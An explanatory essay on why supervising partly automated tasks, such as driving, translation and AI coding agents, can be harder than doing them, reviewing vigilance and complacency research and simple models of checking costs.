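# Why supervising a partly automated task can be harder than doing it: driving, editing and AI assistants

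## What a supervisor of an automated system has to do

In partial automation, a machine does most of a task while a person remains responsible for noticing and correcting its failures. Examples include a car that steers and brakes itself on a motorway while the driver watches, an airliner on autopilot, a machine translation that a translator corrects before delivery, and a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software by itself) whose user checks the result. The supervisor is the person who watches or checks the machine's work and may step in.

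In "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper on industrial plants and flight decks, Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt that supervising a machine is easier than doing the task, even when the machine does most of the work. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, applies her argument to AI assistants. Hardly anyone disputes that supervisors miss failures or catch them late, but researchers disagree about why. It is also often unclear whether the same people would have done better without the machine.

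### From looking to acting

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines supervising in a way that also applies outside driving. The driver monitors the system's performance, responds when it does something inappropriate, and completes whatever part of the driving it leaves undone. SAE's example is adaptive cruise control, which is supposed to hold a steady gap to the car in front. When the gap shrinks in a curve, the driver notices and brakes.

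The driver in that example has to be looking at the road, notice that the gap is shrinking, understand that the system has stopped keeping its distance, decide to step in, and brake hard enough. A lapse at any of these steps has the same visible result, which is that the car does not slow enough. Accidents are therefore poor evidence of which step failed, because a driver who was looking at a phone and a driver who watched the gap close but trusted the system can leave identical traces.

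Supervision clearly makes the understanding step harder. People who do their own braking know whether they are about to brake, but a supervisor has to judge the road and also guess what the machine will do next. When the system brakes later than the supervisor would, it looks for a second or so exactly as if it had failed.

The same steps apply to desk work. The user of a coding agent opens the changed files, spots an odd line, works out whether it is wrong or just unfamiliar, decides whether it matters, and fixes it or sends it back. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that groups these steps under monitoring and intervening. It adds that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something needs doing and have the power to do it. An employee who may read an AI system's decisions but cannot stop them is not a safeguard,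 even though they bear the responsibility.

### The driving levels

For cars, SAE International defines six levels, which are one way of grading the degree of automation (how much of a task the machine does):

- Level 0: the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- Level 1: the system handles either steering or speed, and the driver does the rest.
- Level 2: the system handles both, while the driver watches the road and supervises.
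- Level 3: the system does all the driving under set conditions, and a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request.
- Level 4: the system also deals with its own failures, if necessary by bringing the car to a safe stop, still under set conditions.
- Level 5: the same, wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could drive.

SAE calls Level 2 "Partial Driving Automation", which is narrower than partial automation in general. For Levels 1 and 2, SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) instructs drivers, "You must constantly supervise these support features." At Level 3, the person need not monitor anything and only has to be receptive to a request to take over. SAE explains the difference with a fire alarm, which people hear without having watched it. The request leads to a takeover, which is the return of control from machine to person while the task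 is still running.

SAE's levels of driving automation record what a designer expects the person to do, not what the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver under SAE's definitions, but is neglecting that role.

### Constant readiness and periodic return

Supervision can be intermittent because the supervisor intervenes only occasionally or because the supervisor is away for part of the task. The driver of a Level 2 car stays at the wheel, ready to intervene, but may finish a journey without having to correct the system. If a correction is needed, the driver has been present for everything the car did but may have only seconds to respond. The user of a coding agent does something else while it works, and then has to reconstruct what it did from what it left behind, but may have hours to do so.

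Gaube and colleagues define oversight to include both time-critical work, such as overseeing autonomous vehicles, and slower deliberation, such as medical or judicial decisions. The same person can do either kind with one product. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, allowed users to take control of the browser themselves. A user could watch for the moment to do so, or go away and inspect the outcome. Agents vary in how long they run before anyone steps in. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before an intervention and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work.

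### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe how a supervisor notices errors. Flagging a real error is a hit, and letting one through is a miss. Flagging correct work is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The threshold is how much suspicion a person needs before responding. A sentry has a lower threshold in wartime than in peacetime, and so responds to fainter noises and challenges more friends by mistake.

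Suppose a machine handles 1,000 items and gets 20 wrong (the numbers are invented). A suspicious supervisor flags 60% of the errors and 5% of the correct items, which makes 12 hits, 8 misses and 49 false alarms. If the same person grows more trusting, with eyesight and knowledge unchanged, the rates might fall to 30% and 0.8%, or 6 hits, 14 misses and 8 false alarms. In signal detection theory, the sensitivity index, d′, measures how well someone can tell errors from correct work. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impression that an error makes and the average impression that correct work makes. Here it is about 1.9 both times, so the supervisor can tell good work from bad as well as before but has a higher threshold for flagging an item. A researcher therefore needs the false alarms as well as the hits to tell whether someone has become worse at seeing errors.

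The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the supervisor notices and corrects. It can be lower than the hit rate, because people sometimes notice an error but fail to correct it.

### Catching fewer errors and getting worse results

People often confuse two claims about partial automation: that people catch fewer errors when they supervise a task than when they do it themselves, and that a person and a machine together do worse than the person alone. These claims need different evidence, and either can be true without the other.

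To test whether people catch less when supervising, an experiment needs a manual condition, in which people do the task without the machine and face the same difficult moments. If supervising drivers miss half the obstacles that a system fails to brake for, this shows that supervising made them worse only if people driving manually miss fewer of the same obstacles. To test whether the person and machine together do worse than the person alone, an experiment only has to compare final results, without tracking who caught each problem.

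Invented numbers show how far apart the answers can be. A person working alone on 1,000 items makes 50 errors.

| | Errors made | Catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 50 | none | 50 |
| Accurate machine, supervised | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| Inaccurate machine, supervised | 100 | 40% | 60 |

The supervisor of the accurate machine corrects only 6 of the 20 items it gets wrong. A person doing those items by hand would get 19 right, if they are no harder for people than the rest. Even so, the finished work has 14 errors, compared with 50 if it had all been done by hand. The supervisor of the inaccurate machine is more alert, but the finished work is worse than if it had been done by hand.

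The point where the advantage changes hands is easy to derive. Call the person's error rate h, the machine's error rate m and the catch rate c. After supervision a share m × (1 − c) of the items is still wrong. That is less than h when

c > 1 − h/m

The right-hand side is the break-even catch rate. For the inaccurate machine it is 1 − 5/10, or 50%, so a supervisor who catches 40% of errors falls short. If that machine erred on 20% of items, the supervisor would have to catch 75% of its errors. For the accurate machine the break-even rate is negative, so even a supervisor who catches nothing lets through fewer errors than the person would make working alone. The calculation is therefore useful only when the machine errs more often than the person.

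*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a fuller model of the choice between doing a task, delegating it, and delegating it and checking the result. In this model, a supervisor who detects an error redoes the item by hand and may also get it wrong. A supervisor who errs on 5% of items done by hand must therefore detect nearly 53% of the machine's errors to correct half of them.

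In published experiments, people did better on average with AI than alone, at least when the AI was generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found an average gain of 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results from 420 papers, collected with a largely automated search. Where experiments also tested the AI by itself (171 results), the pair did worse than the stronger partner by 0.35 standard deviations, which does not mean that people did worse with AI than without it. Their earlier *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which covered mostly older kinds of AI, showed the same pattern. The averages are a weak guide to any particular job, because they mix decisions with creative work, and speed with accuracy, and the results vary widely. People gained more from the AI where it was the stronger partner, which is consistent with the break-even calculation.

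### Severity, wrong corrections and time

The break-even rate treats every error as equally bad. If the person's 50 errors are misspelt names and the 14 the supervisor misses are wrong doses of a drug, the machine has not helped. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for the stakes with a rule that review is worthwhile when the chance that an item is wrong exceeds r + k/L, where r is the chance that it is still wrong after review, k is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) provides figures for this rule from a test with AI reviewers, though the arithmetic is the same for people. A full check of nine company results takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, so a perfect check is worthwhile once the error rate passes 4.5%. If the check leaves 1% of the drafts wrong, the threshold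 rises to 5.5%. If a missed error wastes only one hour, even a perfect check is worthwhile only above 45%.

Supervisors also spoil correct work. In the invented example, the accurate machine gets 980 items right. A supervisor who wrongly changes 4% of those adds 39 errors to the 14 that slipped through, and the total of 53 eliminates the machine's advantage. With the inaccurate machine, wrongly changing 1% of the correct items raises the break-even catch rate from 50% to 59%.

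Even experts can misjudge when to overrule an automated system. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed seven sets of clinical decisions in which doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw an AI's, then made a final decision. With scans of injured knees, radiologists kept a correct diagnosis despite wrong AI advice 202 times, and kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice 238 times. Their final decisions were right 77% of the time, compared with 76% for their unaided diagnoses and 80% for the AI. In all seven sets, the doctors' final decisions were more accurate than their first diagnoses, and in three they were also more accurate than the AI's. But these doctors had diagnosed each case themselves before seeing any advice, which put them in a better position than a supervisor, who usually starts from the machine's answer.

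Checking also takes time. In Huang and colleagues' model, the cost of a delegated task is the cost of running the machine, checking its work and redoing whatever the checker finds wrong. Say a task takes a person 30 minutes, a check takes 12, and the machine errs on 10% of items. A supervisor exactly at break-even then matches the accuracy of manual work in about 13 and a half minutes per item, which many employers would call a success. If the check takes as long as the task, the same supervisor has gained nothing. It is also hard to guess from a system's accuracy how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents for businesses, two systems only 0.3 points apart in accuracy needed 39.2% and 29.6% human review to reach the same reliability target. *READY or Not* treats the success rate of human review as something to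 measure or openly assume, which seems right, since an organisation can't use the break-even rate without knowing its own catch rate.

### When the task cannot pause

In a moving car, noticing, understanding and acting must also fit into the time available. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers 150 metres in five seconds. A driver who is five seconds from an obstacle might look up after two seconds, take one and a half to make sense of the scene, and take one more to decide and move. If the car then needs another second to swerve clear, the total is five and a half seconds, and the driver is half a second too late even though every step went as it should.

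The difficulty of taking over therefore depends largely on how much warning the person gets. A Level 3 system has to request a takeover early enough for the person to respond. In one of SAE International's examples, a radar sensor fails and the car slows down but keeps driving for several seconds while the person resumes control. A Level 2 driver has no assurance of a timely warning, because the system can recognise only some of what happens on the road. The driver may get no sign of a problem until it is already happening.

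The condition disappears in untimed checking, where people review finished or paused work at their own pace and can undo it. Being able to undo the work matters as much as the pace. A user who returns to a coding agent after an hour can reverse a bad edit, but if the agent has emailed a customer or deleted the only copy of a file, the user is too late to prevent the error.

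## The view that attention fails when little happens

One explanation for missed failures is that people cannot keep watching for something that hardly ever happens. On this view, even a driver who badly wants to stay alive will notice less after half an hour of uneventful motorway driving, because the ability to watch declines or attention drifts. If so, partial automation requires sustained attention that people cannot give, and a more reliable machine makes the problem worse by giving them even less to notice.

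This view rests on the vigilance decrement, the tendency of people to miss more rare signals the longer they watch for them. Research on it began with people who had strong reasons to pay attention.

### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrew on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. The operators were well trained and plainly motivated, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, but they missed more and more blips as a watch went on. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he published his results in 1948.

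*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes the apparatus. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or on about one step in a hundred, it jumped twice the usual distance, and the participant had to report the jump. Some sessions lasted one hour, some lasted two, and others consisted of two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

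Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. After the half-hour break, people did as well as they had at the start. Later studies found that most of the decline came even earlier. According to a 1974 review that the National Academies chapter cites, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

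Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. In one condition, participants watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. They did worse overall, but improved sharply when the only call came an hour in and encouraged them to try harder. In another condition, a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, where participants had been told to expect more signals. This made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect either, so the interruption probably helped more than the encouragement.

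That result supports the claim that good intentions are not enough, but people who can recover at the sound of a telephone can still see the signal. Klein and Feltmate add that telling people how they are doing can also reduce or eliminate the decline. The clock test is therefore better evidence that people stop watching than that they become unable to watch.

Other species provide some of the best evidence that attitude doesn't fully explain lapses in attention. Klein and Feltmate cite a 2019 comparison in which, over three periods of roughly four minutes, detection fell from about 80% to 70% in humans and from about 57% to 40% in jumping spiders. Dolphins seem to be an exception. In one study they kept detecting tones for at least 120 hours, perhaps because they can sleep with half the brain at a time.

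Neither the clock test nor the laboratory experiments that followed it had a manual condition, because watching was the whole task. They show that detection falls during a watch, but not that people would have caught more by doing the work themselves.

### Hard work, boredom or weakening control

Psychologists disagree about why detection falls. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that watching is hard, stressful work that uses up a limited mental capacity faster than people can restore it. This resource-depletion account predicts a steeper decline when signals are harder to tell from the background or when people are short of sleep. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that found both. The account also predicts that watchers will feel strained. In 2003, Grier, Warm, Dember and colleagues found that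 performance declined in two different watching tasks, and people reported equally high workload and stress in both.

Nobody has established what runs out. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) describes depletion as "at best a qualitative and vague model". Glucose is one candidate, but Hemmerich and colleagues note reports that low blood sugar did not impair sustained attention. A more elaborate version of this idea adds a reserve of stored glycogen, which the brain uses when the task seems worth the effort. That might explain the reports, but it has had little testing.

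According to the boredom account, attention fails because the task demands too little, so people begin to respond mechanically and think about other things. If so, a more demanding or varied task should help, which is almost the opposite of what the depletion account predicts. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence for the boredom account too. In some experiments, people did better when they had a second task or when the main one was more engaging, and in another, people reported more off-task thoughts as time went on.

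Both accounts could be right if the best level of demand is in the middle. In one experiment by Luna and colleagues, performance declined with a low or a high mental load but held steady with an intermediate one. A later study did not reproduce the pattern. The idea is also too easy to fit to results afterwards, unless researchers can say beforehand which level of demand counts as intermediate.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a different compromise in 2015. They argued that total attentional capacity stays the same throughout a watch, but that the mind wanders by default and the control needed to keep it on a task weakens with time. If so, attention to private thoughts should rise as attention to the task falls. This account fits Mackworth's telephone call better than depletion does, because a sudden reason to refocus could bring back capacity that had shifted to private thoughts. Hemmerich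 and colleagues report some experimental support for the account, but they consider it little tested and find its explanation of why control weakens rather abstract.

Attention may decline because people, often without realizing it, weigh the value of watching against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about. If so, the decline is partly a choice, which weakens the claim that motives are irrelevant.

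### A stricter threshold, lower sensitivity or a lapse

These accounts also differ over what changes in the watcher. In signal detection theory, a watcher can catch fewer signals because of lower sensitivity or because of a stricter threshold for reporting them, which also reduces false alarms. Depletion theorists usually expect sensitivity to fall.

A driver whose sensitivity has dropped cannot tell a drifting car from one making a normal correction. A driver with a stricter threshold for acting notices the drift but waits to see whether the system will correct it. A clearer display might help the first driver but would help the second less.

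In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity usually fell during a watch. The average fall was roughly 0.73 standard deviations. This seemed to settle an argument that began in 1963, but most people in these experiments make hardly any false alarms, which makes sensitivity hard to measure.

Suppose an observer catches 80% of signals early in a watch and 63% later, and flags none of the 100 harmless events in either period. The formula for d′ does not work with a rate of zero, so the researcher enters half an event, or 0.5%. The calculated d′ then drops from about 3.4 to 2.9, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. But a threshold half a standard deviation stricter would have reduced hits by the same amount with no change in sensitivity. It would normally have reduced false alarms too, but the observed count was already zero.

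In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek tested this by making false alarms more likely. Participants watched a series of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the words included animals without four legs, which were as common as the targets and easy to mistake for them. Sensitivity appeared to fall when the researchers counted every word. When they compared only the targets with the misleading animals, they found that participants' threshold for responding had become stricter but their sensitivity had not fallen.

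Fraulini and colleagues (2017) replied that this argument ignored crucial findings from 70 years of vigilance research. Klein and Feltmate agree that the argument left out much of the literature, and think it unwarranted to conclude that sensitivity never falls. But they accept that a measured fall can be an artefact of scarce false alarms or of periods when people stop responding altogether.

Those periods, or lapses, differ from both a stricter threshold and lower sensitivity. If the invented observer's mind were elsewhere for a fifth of the time, hits would fall from 80% to 64%, almost exactly as before. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani separated the three by measuring how detection varied with signal strength early and late in a watch. They found a stricter threshold, lower sensitivity and more lapses. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a large existing dataset, they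 found evidence for lapses in place of the earlier evidence for lower sensitivity. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies using this method have found that only the threshold and lapses contribute reliably to the decline.

The recent evidence therefore favours the view that people stop attending, or become reluctant to respond, over the view that they gradually lose the ability to see the signals. The reluctance may even be learned. In a 1978 analysis of 30 studies, Craig found that people tend to start a watch expecting more signals than they get, then report fewer as they discover how rare the signals are.

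### Pilots on a routine watch

Few jobs involve watching a single pointer for two hours. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) studied a more realistic monitoring task, using 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors and calls out when the aircraft approaches or leaves assigned altitudes. In a full-motion simulator, each participant monitored two arrivals and one approach while a colleague flew, sometimes by hand and sometimes with the automation on. These flights lasted about 16 and a half minutes on average and included three callouts each. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the participant whether their thoughts were on the flight.

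The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot made all nine. They did no worse on the third callout of a segment than on the first. Casner and Schooler conclude that depletion explained none of the misses, pointing out that much of the decline seen in laboratory studies occurs within 15 minutes. That seems too confident, because with only 47 or 48 callouts at each position, they could easily have overlooked a drop of ten percentage points in the share of callouts made.

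What else the pilots were doing made a much larger difference:

| When the callout was due | Callouts made | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only monitoring | 93 of 113 | 82% |
| Also talking or operating equipment | 11 of 26 | 42% |

The pilots reported off-task thoughts 36% of the time. During the approaches, which had long gaps between callouts, they fitted most of these thoughts into the gaps and seldom missed a callout as a result. The arrivals had few gaps, and the pilots made only 68% of the callouts that came before they reported off-task thoughts, compared with 91% of those that came before they reported thinking about the flight. This suggests that the pilots had a fair amount of control over when they daydreamed, but less control over whether they daydreamed at all.

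Casner and Schooler linked 23 of the 35 misses to distraction, off-task thoughts or both, and could not explain the other 12. *Mission Impossible?*, UC Santa Barbara's announcement of the study, suggests that people may be inherently bad at watching computers work and that better selection or training is unlikely to help. The experiment didn't test either remedy, and Casner and Schooler propose both in their paper as ways to manage mind wandering.

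The experiment also does not show that monitoring is harder than flying. Participants flew some segments themselves, but the researchers scored callouts only when they were monitoring, so misses cannot be compared with manual flying. Off-task thoughts can be compared between roles. With the automation at its highest level, participants reported them 21% of the time when they were the pilot flying and 41% when they were the pilot monitoring. They were mostly watching the automation in both roles and spent similar amounts of time on other activities, so the difference is hard to explain by how little was happening. Casner and Schooler suggest that the monitoring role itself may make pilots feel less involved.

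### Is the decline a product of the experiment?

Hancock (2013, *In search of vigilance*) objects to the idea of an attention failure. He calls the vigilance decrement iatrogenic, a word for illness that doctors cause. He argues that when other people make an observer stare at a display on which almost nothing happens, the observer sensibly adapts by giving it less attention, and psychologists then record this adaptation as a defect. In his view, being compelled to keep watching also helps explain why the task is stressful, and the people who design such work should fix the problem.

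Hemmerich and colleagues reply that the decline also occurs outside the laboratory. They cite studies of automated driving in which drivers got worse at detecting critical events over time, and similar findings from surveillance and military monitoring.

The reply partly answers the objection by showing that the decline isn't limited to clocks and flashing lights. Watching the road is also hard to call meaningless when a crash could kill the driver. But someone supervising an automated car is also required to watch a display that someone else designed. If compulsory monitoring causes the decline, as Hancock argues, the decline should appear in automated cars too. A better test would show people the same rare events with and without letting them choose when to watch.

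For partial automation, the disagreement is mainly about who is to blame. In *On The Nature Of Vigilance* (2017), Hancock expects sustained attention to become more important as automation spreads. If he is right, telling supervisors to concentrate harder is a poor remedy, and it would be better to design systems that need less watching.

### Busy people and early misses

In 1972, while the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were trying to work out why a landing-gear light had not come on, which turned out to be a burned-out bulb, their aircraft descended unnoticed into the Florida Everglades. Theories of boredom and depletion do little to explain accidents like this one, in which the crew were busy, or why the pilots in the simulator missed more than half their callouts while occupied with other duties. A supervisor with other work needs to divide attention well, which is a different problem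 from sustaining it.

Keeping people busy can prevent their detection from declining over time, but they may still miss signals. The National Academies chapter describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. Detection fell little or not at all, but people missed signals throughout. In an experiment by Jerison with three displays, by contrast, performance was impaired from the first signal onward.

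A theory that attention declines over time also doesn't explain why people miss signals at the start. In curves that Klein and Feltmate reproduce from three early laboratories, people at first detected only about 67% to 85% of signals. Some of those misses may be due to the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The airline pilots were at least as likely to be thinking about something else at the start of a segment as later, even before the aircraft had begun to descend. Casner and Schooler suggest that experienced pilots already know how seldom anything happens, which a novice in a laboratory needs time to learn.

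## The view that people sensibly watch a reliable machine less

Someone who knows that a machine rarely fails has a good reason to look at something else. A translator who has found nothing to correct in the last 200 machine-translated sentences may skim the next 50 and use the time to work on a clumsy passage elsewhere. If that is a good use of the time, supervisors miss some errors because they are following a sensible policy, and they would miss those errors even with perfect concentration.

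Researchers usually call this behaviour complacency, which means checking a machine too little to catch its failures, usually after it has worked well for some time. In the 1970s, the coding manual for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of aircraft incidents, defined it as self-satisfaction based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Much of the argument since has been about whether the assumption is unjustified.

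### Three tasks and an imperfect computer

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, suspected that people become complacent when a machine always behaves the same way. They drew on Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, a fixed attitude that people form when they first encounter a device and that grows stronger each time it behaves as before. A computer that always failed at the same rate should therefore produce more complacency than one whose performance kept changing, even if both made the same number of errors.

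To test this, they had 24 adults work on a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level. Their third task was to watch four gauges, though a computer did most of this. The pointer on one of the gauges shifted away from the middle of its scale sixteen times every ten minutes. When the computer detected the shift, a red light came on and the pointer returned to normal within four seconds. When the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the shift and press a key before the fault disappeared by itself.

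In the constant condition, half the participants had a computer that caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten minutes, and half had one that caught nine. In the varying condition, the computer switched between these two rates every ten minutes. In both conditions, the computer left people an average of 4.5 faults to catch every ten minutes.

The conditions did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later ten-minute block, people caught significantly more of the computer's failures when its reliability varied. Their catch rate passed 80% after about 40 minutes when reliability varied, but stayed low when it was constant. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's fault detection. People who had worked with constant reliability improved, but they still caught fewer faults than those who had worked with varying reliability.

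This final stage had the largest effect on the combined performance of person and computer. While the better computer was running, it corrected 87.5% of the faults even if its supervisor ignored the gauges. Once it stopped, every fault the supervisor missed went uncorrected. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that a 99% reliable computer could leave people just as unprepared for a total failure, but they did not test one.

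*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. When people had only the gauges to supervise, they caught the failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether reliability was constant. This counts against the view that attention fails when little happens. People did badly when they had other work, which suggests that they missed failures because they were looking at the other tasks or thinking about them.

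The 1992 report is weaker evidence that supervising is harder than doing. Every participant first did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, and both groups caught most of the gauge faults. But no group continued by hand for the full two hours, and the instructions changed. During practice, the researchers asked people to give the three tasks equal attention. Once the computer took over the gauges, they told people to focus on the other two tasks while still catching whatever the computer missed. Participants who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions. Everyone received the same instructions, so the change does not explain why constant reliability led to more misses, but it may explain some of the drop in fault detection from the manual stage.

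### Did people gain anything by looking less?

If people looked at the gauges less in order to do better at the other tasks, their scores on those tasks should have risen. A companion experiment in the 1992 report shows that such a gain is possible. A computer took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time, between periods in which people did all three by hand. People were better at tracking the target and watching the gauges while the computer handled another task, although the benefit generally shrank with practice. They also gave the computer only moderate attention. When asked afterwards, they reported 50% of the small irregularities in its tracking, 40% in its gauge-watching and 25% in its fuel management.

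In the complacency experiment, however, people who missed more failures were not significantly better at tracking or fuel management. With so few participants, the researchers could have failed to detect a modest gain, especially in fuel management, where scores in the companion experiment varied greatly from person to person. But the result doesn't support the simplest version of the sensible view, in which people accept more missed failures in return for better work on other tasks, and the only benefit may have been some rest.

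### A single failure in half an hour

Automation that fails two to seven times every ten minutes is a poor model of an autopilot, which rarely fails. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Participants supervised a simple task, a complex task, or the complex task while doing other work. In the first and third groups, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. People who supervised only the complex task did equally well early and late.

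The results for the complex task fit the view that people sensibly watch a reliable machine less. Each uneventful minute is further evidence that the machine works, so a person with other things to do should look at it less as the session goes on. A person with nothing else to do loses little by looking, and should continue. But people who supervised the simple task had nothing else to do, and they still got worse. The vigilance decrement explains that result better. These comparisons are all between kinds of supervision, so they do not show whether people doing the task by hand would have noticed the failure.

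### How often a supervisor should look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency" in 2000. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes them as saying that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They argued that a missed signal does not show that someone looked too seldom, because a person with several things to watch cannot watch them all at once, and even the best schedule of checks will miss some failures. To show that someone was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often that person should have looked and then show that they looked less often. Experiments on complacency have usually just counted missed or late detections.

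A simple inspection model illustrates what such a standard could look like (the numbers are invented). A supervisor looks at a machine every t minutes, and each look costs c, in effort or in time taken from other work. The machine fails r times a minute on average. A failure continues until the next look, and costs k for every minute it runs. Since a failure is equally likely to begin at any moment between two looks, it runs for t/2 minutes on average. The total cost per minute is then

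c/t + r × k × t/2

Looking more often raises the cost of the looks and lowers the cost of the failures. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal, which happens when

t = √(2c/(r × k))

With c = 1 and k = 2, the best schedules for a fairly reliable machine and a very reliable one are:

| | One failure per 100 minutes | One failure per 10,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between looks | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |
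| Average time a failure runs | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Total cost per minute | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Failures noticed within 10 minutes | 100% | 10% |

The supervisor of the very reliable machine lets each failure run ten times longer, yet the total loss from checking and failures is only a tenth as high. Someone who looked at that machine every ten minutes would lose about 0.1 a minute, five times as much as necessary, and nearly all of it from looks that found nothing.

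If a researcher counts a failure as caught only when the supervisor notices it within ten minutes, the catch rate falls from 100% for the less reliable machine to 10% for the very reliable one. Yet both supervisors follow the best possible schedule. An accident investigator is even more likely to misjudge the supervisor of the very reliable machine, because investigators arrive after a failure and find a person who may not have looked at the machine for an hour. They do not see the thousands of minutes in which there was no failure to notice.

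### Applying a standard to the gauges

In the complacency experiment, an uncorrected gauge fault lasted only ten seconds. Someone who looks every ten seconds catches every fault, while looking every 20 seconds catches half and every 40 seconds a quarter. Each extra look adds the same chance of finding a fault until the looks are ten seconds apart. So if a look is worth the attention it takes, the person should look every ten seconds. Otherwise, the person should ignore the gauges completely.

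With two failures every ten minutes, a look has a 1 in 30 chance of finding one, so looking is worthwhile if missing a failure is more than 30 times as bad as spending a look. With seven failures, the chance is about 1 in 9, and missing one needs to be only about nine times as bad. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the other tasks and also to catch the computer's failures, so it is unclear how much a missed failure mattered compared with a badly tracked target. The misses alone therefore can't show whether people looked too little.

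In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply a standard for this kind of simulation. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and calculated the best one, which was the same however reliable the automation was. The ten-second calculation gives a similar answer if a missed fault is worse than 30 looks, because the person should then look every ten seconds with either computer.

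Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to data from earlier research and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently. This counts against the claim that these people were already making the best use of their attention. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it less efficient as they got used to a reliable machine. This looks more like slow learning than growing neglect. The study compares people with an ideal supervisor, not with people doing the task by hand, so it cannot show that supervising is harder.

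### When looking less stops being sensible

The inspection model assumes that the supervisor knows how often the machine fails, which is hard to learn when failures are rare. To be 95% confident that a machine fails less than once in 10,000 minutes, a person would have to watch it run for about 30,000 minutes, or 500 hours, without a failure. After ten hours without one, they could be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 200 minutes. With the costs used earlier, a supervisor who cautiously assumed one failure in 200 minutes would look every 14 minutes instead of every 100.

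Someone who overestimates a machine's reliability and looks every 100 minutes, when it fails once in 100 minutes, loses about 1 unit a minute, five times the lowest possible loss. If failures persist until someone finds them, most looks will turn up a failure, so the supervisor will soon discover the mistake.

In the gauge task, by contrast, missed faults disappeared. A person who caught two or three of the seven failures in ten minutes saw about as many as a perfect supervisor of the better computer would have. That person could reasonably have concluded that the computer was more reliable than it was. This may help explain why people's catch rates in the constant condition did not differ significantly between the computer that caught 14 faults and the one that caught nine. People who seldom look see few failures, so even if they act sensibly on what they have seen, they can overestimate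 the computer's reliability for a long time.

The failure rate can also change. Tan and colleagues use the term silent reliability degradation for a machine that gets worse without any explicit sign. People then have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while they keep working, and those who check least see the fewest errors. They need some extra checks just to find out whether the failure rate has changed, unless someone plants failures for them to find.

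Very large losses create another difficulty. If each minute of a failure on the very reliable machine caused a loss of 20,000 instead of 2, the best interval would drop from 100 minutes to one. The model can account for losses that large, but it averages them over a long run of failures. Averaging makes sense for misspelt names, where the time saved on a thousand documents can outweigh a few mistakes. But a driver who dies in the first failure can't make up for that loss with effort saved over many trips. The person who saves effort may also not be the one who suffers the loss. When an employee reviews an automated decision about someone else's benefits, the employee makes the effort of checking, but the claimant suffers most of the harm from a mistake.

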